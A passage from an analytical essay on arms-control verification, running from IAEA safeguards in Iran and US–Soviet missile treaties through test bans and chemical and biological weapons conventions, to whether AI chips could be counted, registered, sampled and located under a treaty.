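Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment facility that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that diplomats suspect the facility is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, but that nobody has confirmed its exact location.

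None of this proves that Iran has moved uranium into a weapons programme. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the inability to verify is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion, and that the 440.9 kg figure is for the stock in June 2025, not today. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the material was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Safeguards are supposed to provide much more than an impression, and inspectors could improve on it only by going in and measuring what is there.

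### Why the method works at all

Despite these failures, material accountancy gives outsiders leverage over nuclear weapons programmes. No state can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its designers and blueprints, so inspectors can track quantities of these materials instead of monitoring everyone who understands the physics.

States also have few ways of getting that material. They can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel, and both require specialised plants. Kuperman and colleagues surveyed the world's civilian enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants in 2014 and found about 25 in operation. An agency with a modest staff can watch 25 plants closely, though it can still miss a secret one, as the IAEA did in Iraq.

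The IAEA's table of significant quantities, which sets out how much plutonium or uranium a bomb might take, was the same in 2022 as in 2001, despite two decades of technical progress. Inspectors can therefore plan around a fixed target, but this creates a difficulty at Rokkasho because the target stays at 8 kg however large the plant becomes. Limits on missiles and warheads avoid this problem of bulk measurement because they apply to separate objects.

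A treaty can use these advantages but cannot create them, because they come from physics and engineering. States, however, grant the right of access and can withdraw it. The IAEA's routine access in Iraq before 1991 was too narrow to expose the secret programme. In Iran, the agency had a declared stock, a known quantity of concern and almost daily inspections, but it lost track of the uranium once inspectors could no longer get in.

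## What arms control treaties counted, and what they verified without counting

The United States and the Soviet Union never submitted their nuclear warheads to accounting like the IAEA's. Their treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers (the silos, submarine tubes and trucks that fire missiles). Other agreements ban nuclear explosions, or weapons that can be made with ordinary laboratory equipment, so inspectors have little or nothing to count. At least one of these agreements has worked well, which weakens the critics' first premise, that nuclear treaties were verifiable because they limited countable things.

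### Launchers as a stand-in for warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that capped launchers for long-range missiles near their existing numbers. Silos and missile submarines take a long time to build and are big enough to show up in satellite photographs. The agreement did not provide for inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) and promised not to interfere with the other side's means or hide launchers from them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties and found ten such promises of non-interference, all in treaties between two states.

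Warheads were much harder to count. One fits in a truck, and a photograph of a storage bunker doesn't show how many are inside. Negotiators therefore counted launchers, but during the 1970s both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each. An American Minuteman III silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or three, so both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads within the agreed limits.

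The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, though they could first remove and keep the nuclear warheads. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single banned missile is a violation, so inspectors don't need an accurate total.

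But range is a matter of performance, and it eventually became the subject of a dispute. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a forbidden range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and container and said its range was 480 km, but nobody could confirm or refute that figure by looking at the equipment. The United States left the treaty that August.

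The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, was the first treaty to limit long-range warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. New START succeeded it.

| Treaty | In force | Main limits | How the parties counted warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles, near existing numbers | They did not |
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | They did not |
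| START | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Mostly by a fixed number for each type of missile |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | By the actual number on each deployed missile, plus one per deployed bomber |

### How New START kept count

New START's ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers included those that were out of use. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this was meant to keep either side from holding a large reserve that would let it suddenly break out of the treaty.

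A counting rule determines how much each object adds to the total. Suppose a country has ten missiles of a type that START rated at ten warheads, each carrying only four. Under START, they would count as 100 warheads, and under New START as 40. The New START figure is more accurate but harder to check, because satellite images can't show what is under a missile's nose cone.

The treaty kept a fixed rule for bombers, counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither side kept its bombers loaded in peacetime, so inspectors would have found no weapons to count. Warheads in storage didn't count either. The limit of 1,550 was therefore not a measure of how many nuclear weapons either country owned.

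Every six months each side gave the other its totals, including the number of warheads on missiles at each base. Between these updates, it notified the other side whenever a weapon changed location or status. Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, according to U.S. State Department slides. If inspectors found a missile whose identifier was missing from the database or listed at another base, they had evidence of a problem without counting the whole arsenal.

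Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how these ten worked. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its cones, which the host could cover to hide their design.

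Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a state secretly put extra warheads on one in twenty of its missiles, could not remove them in time, and the inspectors chose at random. Their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in one year, and 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% in three years.

If the state cheated on one missile in five, the chance of detection in the first year would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The quota was therefore much better at exposing large violations, which could alter the military balance, than small ones. The State Department also valued inspections as a deterrent, since a government that files false figures can't know which missile the inspectors will choose.

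### Monitoring the factories at Votkinsk and in Utah

A database covers only the missiles a state has declared. To guard against undeclared ones, the INF Treaty let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

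American inspectors at the Votkinsk plant were looking for the SS-20, a banned missile that the plant had once made. The plant still produced the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, and missiles left the plant in closed canisters, so counting canisters was not enough. Inspectors measured any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, X-rayed the canisters and could have up to eight canisters opened each year.

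START kept the American monitors at Votkinsk, but their purpose was now to count the mobile missiles leaving the plant, which travel by truck and are harder to find than missiles in silos. The monitoring ended when START expired in December 2009. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the Bush administration had agreed to give it up, and Russia refused to restore it under New START. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. The Union of Concerned Scientists still expected the new system as a whole to detect any militarily significant breach.

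### What remained after inspections stopped

Russia blocked New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*. Russia stopped sending data but said it would respect the limits. The United States had to judge this claim without declarations or inspections, much as it had judged Soviet compliance with SALT I.

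The U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the warhead limit in its last declaration, and the department said Russia might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of the year. It added that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty without removing it. American analysts could still draw on twelve years of earlier exchanges, which probably made them more confident that there were no large violations than satellites alone could have.

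New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode released two days later, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, there were no formal limits, unspoken understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits temporarily, but Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

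On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable. Trump said China would want the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for China stopping its build-up.

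The satellites, identifiers and inspection procedures used to verify New START would work as well now as they did in 2011. The treaty lapsed because the parties no longer agreed on whom to limit and by how much, and better verification would not have resolved that disagreement.

### The 1963 test ban

A nuclear test is an event, so inspectors have nothing to count in a state that complies with a test ban. Negotiators in the 1950s and early 1960s argued about whether other countries would detect a test. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no international control. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a history of the talks published with the treaty's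 text, describes the exchange.

Underground tests were the main difficulty. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while a buried one may look like a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight countries proposed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land, ten on ships, and aircraft flights. They accepted that inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site of a tremor to find its cause. American tests later showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had believed, particularly for tremors below magnitude 4.75.

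The dispute then narrowed to the number of visits. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev, who had succeeded Bulganin, often said that three would be enough and that any more would amount to spying.

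A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made matters worse. Late in 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed he had offered two to four inspections a year, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed his account.

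American and Soviet officials met ten more times in January 1963. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks shows that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and figures for the background noise at three proposed sites for automatic ones. The Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would still consider only two or three.

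The record suggests that a full test ban failed over more than the gap between three and seven inspections a year. The two sides also disagreed about the area inspectors could search, the make-up of the teams and which tremors would justify a visit. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, telling his Soviet counterparts that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections. The number of inspections also mattered less than the argument over it suggests. If 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 4% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 10% chance. Good seismic data would have raised both figures by pointing inspectors to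 the most suspicious tremors.

When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators left out underground tests and finished within ten days. Their treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides believed their existing systems could detect a violation. It also bans an underground explosion if the debris spreads beyond the country's borders. It does not limit stocks or provide for inspectors.

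The negotiators also made the ban broader than its purpose required. An early draft would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to move earth, if the parties agreed to them. The United States gave up that exception in exchange for a withdrawal clause. The official explanation was that telling a peaceful explosion from a weapon test would have required additional controls. Because the ban covered peaceful explosions too, a state only had to detect an explosion, not establish its purpose.

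The 1963 treaty was easy to verify partly because it permitted underground tests, which were hard to detect. As a result, it did little to limit the arms race. American agencies began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August, the month the treaty was signed, and both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

### A sensor network for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests too. Its first article, reproduced in Latvijas Vēstnesis' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, commits each state not to carry out any nuclear explosion. The treaty does not limit the size of arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* describes the duties that support the ban, including supplying data from monitoring stations and permitting on-site inspections.

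The monitoring system has 337 planned facilities: 170 seismic stations that detect vibrations in the ground, 60 stations that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples. Analysts work out where an event happened from the small differences in when several stations record it.

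Analysts tell a test from an earthquake by comparing two types of seismic wave. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong sideways (shear) waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mostly produces compression waves. This comparison doesn't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one, but radioactive xenon can, because nuclear fission produces it and it may leak through cracks in the rock. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton, seismic stations detected the explosion at once and a station in Canada picked up traces of xenon about two weeks later. The network found no xenon after the 2009 test.

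Small or muffled tests are harder. For explosions in hard rock at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists have fitted the relation

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A one-kiloton test would therefore have a magnitude of about 4.5. If a state set it off in a large underground cavity, the signal might shrink by a factor of up to 70, which would lower the magnitude by log₁₀(70) ≈ 1.85, to about 2.6. The world has more than a million earthquakes of magnitude 2 to 2.9 every year. Digging a suitable cavity in secret and keeping the gases inside would be difficult, but the treaty bans explosions of every size and the network can't detect the smallest ones. In 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss US allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association.

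The treaty has never entered into force. The United States hasn't ratified it, and Russia cited this when it revoked its own ratification in November 2023, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. A preparatory commission built the monitoring system anyway, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, so nobody can use them to resolve a dispute like the one over China.

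### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the clearest case of a ban without verification. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state can use the same bacteria and equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so whether it is violating the treaty depends mostly on its purpose.

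The size of a germ stockpile means little, because a laboratory could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial. With enough nutrients, a bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can multiply into about a trillion cells in 20 hours. Anthrax therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium. In this respect, germs are closer to AI model weights, which are also easy to copy, than to nuclear material.

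The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Western governments had suspected the truth for years, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors.

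Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. A state can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In 2022 Russia became the first state to request an investigation this way, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted the request down.

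### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines the forbidden weapon by its purpose, yet it has an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks, the last of them in the United States in 2023. These stocks were comparatively simple to account for because their owners had admitted to having them.

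Civilian industry was harder, so the drafters sorted chemicals into lists according to their risk and their peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the agents on the strictest list, such as sarin, for purposes like research and protection. Thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can easily be turned into mustard gas, is on a second list. A government must declare any plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit plants that make more than ten. For phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War now used to make plastics, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes. Inspectors check whether a plant's equipment and records fit its declared production, and look for signs of chemicals on the strictest list.

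Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of OPCW inspectors at about 100. In a normal year they visit roughly 240 of some 5,000 declared industrial sites, or each site about once every 20 years on average, although plants that handle riskier chemicals receive more visits. A government can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights against a violator backed by a great power, and propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger inspections under an AI treaty.

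The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals have gaps. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The sarin suggested that Syria had kept some chemicals back or made more. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is needed to treat water. The nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was also unlisted until member states added its chemical family in 2019.

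Andersson Sundén and colleagues regard AI as a harder case than chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But other chemicals used in weapons, such as thiodiglycol and phosgene, have many civilian uses, and inspectors have found a workable, if imperfect, way to monitor them. Two of the researchers' other objections are stronger. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Senior AI engineers may also earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors, so an AI inspectorate would struggle to keep its staff.

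### Detectable signs

The first premise is too narrow, because a treaty can be verified without an inventory if outsiders can detect some sign of a violation and that sign is closely tied to what the treaty forbids. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests met both conditions. Silos were easy to detect, but outsiders could infer little from them about the number of warheads. A germ culture in a vaccine laboratory meets neither condition, which is a large part of why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

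The critics can account for this by replacing their argument about counting with a better one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens, and attempts to read a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This argument applies fully to a treaty that limits what AI systems can do.

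This argument has less force against a treaty that limits hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that nuclear and AI verification plausibly share several difficulties, such as restricting companies as well as governments and checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items. A limit on chips would most resemble SALT I. The parties would count a proxy for the capability they feared, and better algorithms could make each permitted chip more capable, much as multiple warheads made each permitted silo more destructive.

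## Whether AI chips can be counted and located

A treaty that capped AI chips would work only if each party could find out how many chips the other had and where they were. Chips are separate objects, so inspectors could in principle count them exactly, but no inspectorate has tried. The public figures are analysts' estimates based on company accounts, and the low and high ends of one estimate of the chips smuggled to China differ by more than a million H100s.

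### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmaking starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines for the finest patterns. It has sold a few hundred and its own engineers maintain them, so it knows where almost all of them are. Chinese factories make AI chips with an older, far more common type of machine. ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

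A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then turns wafers into processors. TSMC does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and it knows how many wafers it has processed for each design. The number of working processors is less certain. An H100 processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so roughly 60 fit on a wafer, and some fail testing. A foundry would get 4.2 million good processors from 100,000 wafers if 70% worked and 4.8 million if 80% did. An inspector who knew only the number of wafers would face the same kind of error as an inspector at a reprocessing plant.

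Controls at the foundry have already failed on a large scale. *The H20 Problem*, published by the American think tank IFP, states that TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced processors for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of US rules.

In the next step, packaging, a factory joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and their sales would give inspectors a second count. An H100 has five stacks, so a state that secretly made a million similar chips would need to obtain about five million stacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, already makes such estimates from public information. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers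 use.

The comparison is rough because different chips need different amounts of memory, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out. Stockpiles also make it less precise. According to IFP, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, stored both processors and memory before US controls took effect. Still, memory limits Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1% by 2028.

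Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines to cloud companies, distributors and resellers. A server maker has a record of its first customer but often can't tell where the machine ends up. Customs records don't reliably show this either, because countries' figures disagree. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nuclear inspectors would call this a shipper/receiver difference. Epoch AI considers it consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

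At the end of the chain, ownership is concentrated again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies keep inventories of their own equipment, but ownership records don't show who uses the chips. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Records are best in the factories and the largest data centres, and worst among the traders in between, where most of the known smuggling has happened.

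### How many chips there are

Measuring a stock of different AI chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' specifications, so two stocks with the same total may perform differently in practice.

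By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres take time to install new chips. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The estimates for Nvidia, whose chips account for over 60% of the total, start from the revenue it reports each quarter. Analysts divide that revenue among its chip models, then divide each share by an estimated price. For example, $25 billion in H100 revenue would mean a million chips sold at $25,000 each, but only about 833,000 at $30,000. Epoch AI checks its results against Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped four million processors of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025.

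Even with this check, the margins of error are wide. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. The figures for Amazon's chips rest on indirect evidence, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally. In most of the database's ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The total should be more accurate because some errors cancel out, but it leaves out smaller manufacturers and still includes retired chips.

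Customs data give a rough idea of where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The top of that range is more than two and a half times the bottom, so an American negotiator who relied on it would know China's supply only roughly.

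### The chip counterpart of a significant quantity

Whether an error of this size matters depends on how few chips a cheat would need. The IAEA can express its errors in significant quantities, and a chip treaty would need a similar unit. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that some American laws use as a compute threshold. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform

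8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

About 8,000 AI chips would cost $200 million at the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes. Many companies and almost any government could afford that.

If inspectors miscounted the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 by 1%, the error would be 200,000 chips, or 25 quantities of 8,000. If they counted only the 12 to 16 million in operation, a 1% error would be 15 to 20 quantities. Today's estimates are far less accurate than that. A 10% error in the world total would be 2 million chips, or 250 quantities.

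The same calculation gives an even worse result for plutonium. The world has more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, so 1% is over 5 tonnes, or more than 600 significant quantities. Nuclear safeguards can still work because inspectors draw up a balance for each part of each plant rather than relying on a world total. Chip inspectors would likewise do better to account for the chips at each data centre and factory.

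The chip unit is also less stable than the IAEA's. Eight kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb however long the builder takes, but the number of chips needed depends on the time available. 16,000 H100s could do the same run in six months, and about 97,000 could do it in 30 days. The owner can then use the same chips for another run. The number also falls as chips improve. About 3,500 TPUv7s would match 8,000 H100s, so negotiators would have to define the limit in units of performance and keep revising the conversion table.

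### How a chip register would work

No international register of AI chips exists, but one could combine New START's database, which gave every missile its own identifier, with the IAEA's method of balancing stocks and flows of nuclear material.

The manufacturer would register each chip after its final test, when it knows which processors work. A printed serial number would not be enough, because smugglers relabel chips. Modern AI processors can be identified cryptographically, because each holds a secret key that should never leave the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record. A dummy with a copied label could not produce a valid signature.

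The seller and the buyer would each report every transfer, including resales, and the chip would stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed its arrival. The register could then work out how many chips each site should have:

expected chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − verified disposals

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what such a balance might reveal. According to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 processors unaccounted for are equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s, or 14 times the quantity above. As with plutonium, the gap doesn't show what happened to the missing items. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing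 chips went to China.

Owners might be tempted to hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If 5% of a stock of 20 million failed each year, owners would report a million broken chips annually, or 125 quantities, and some of those might still work. Owners would therefore have to hand over broken chips or destroy them in front of inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles under the INF Treaty.

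Chips sold before the register began would be harder to deal with. Their owners would have to declare them, as states declare nuclear material in their initial reports to the IAEA, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. These chips would soon be a small share of the world stock if it kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025. They would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, though an owner who hid 8,000 of them at the start would still have them all.

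Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre has 300,000 registered H100s, the capacity of the world's largest site in June 2025 according to Epoch AI, and its owner has secretly removed 8,000. If inspectors tried to verify the identity of 86 randomly chosen registered chips on the spot, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the 8,000 were missing from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would need about 5,800 checks for the same chance, which is still manageable.

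Sampling cannot detect chips that were never registered, just as safeguards at Iraq's declared sites did not detect its secret nuclear programme. To account for unregistered chips, inspectors would have to watch production. Monitors could live beside the packaging plants and count what came out, as Americans did at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk. China would have to admit monitors to its plants too, and they would still miss any secret plant.

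### Smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how chips disappear when nobody tracks them after the first sale.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI later compared this estimate with ChinaTalk's and its own, converting all three to H100-equivalents.

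| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Range in units of 8,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 2–75 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 24–163 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 36–200 |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips in public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up for undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. For the scaling, the researchers assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, and they concede that the evidence doesn't let them choose confidently within that range.

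ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market model follows the CNAS method, so the rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Other evidence of smuggling comes from C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, which used Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world stock, so smuggling alone could produce an error three times as large as the 1% in the calculation above.

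In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, they allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth to a front company, and prosecutors specify $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia denied any knowledge of the scheme and said strict compliance was a top priority. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a November 2025 indictment over chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States.

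Smuggling under export controls does not directly predict cheating under a treaty, because selling restricted American chips is legal inside China and the Chinese authorities have no reason to stop it. A treaty would oblige them to register every chip on their territory. Smuggled chips would still make the opening declaration awkward, since their owners would have to admit to having them and the United States would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for it.

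### Location by signal delay

Location verification means checking remotely that a chip is where its owner says it is, and it could replace some visits by inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method using trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay.

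No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore, some 300 km away, gets a reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,200 km of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away and the mainland is further still, so the chip can't be in either. A reply that took 30 milliseconds would be much less informative, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or it might be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Delays can only make a chip seem further away than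 it is, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

The method suits export controls better than arms control between China and the United States. American customs officials want to know which country a chip is in, and a radius of 1,000 km is often precise enough for that. A treaty inspector would want to know whether a chip in China was in a declared data centre or in a secret one 500 km away. To place the chip within 10 km over fibre, the server would have to measure a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds, so it would have to be almost beside the data centre, on Chinese territory and with Chinese consent.

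The method also has weaknesses common to most remote checks. A chip doesn't reply if its owner has disconnected it, but it may also fail to reply because it is broken or in storage. The result is only as trustworthy as the secret key inside the chip and the landmark server that measures the delay. With a register, inspectors could at least use the method to identify which chips to ask about. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, but that is very different from a trial with millions of chips, some of whose owners want to deceive the server.

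### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

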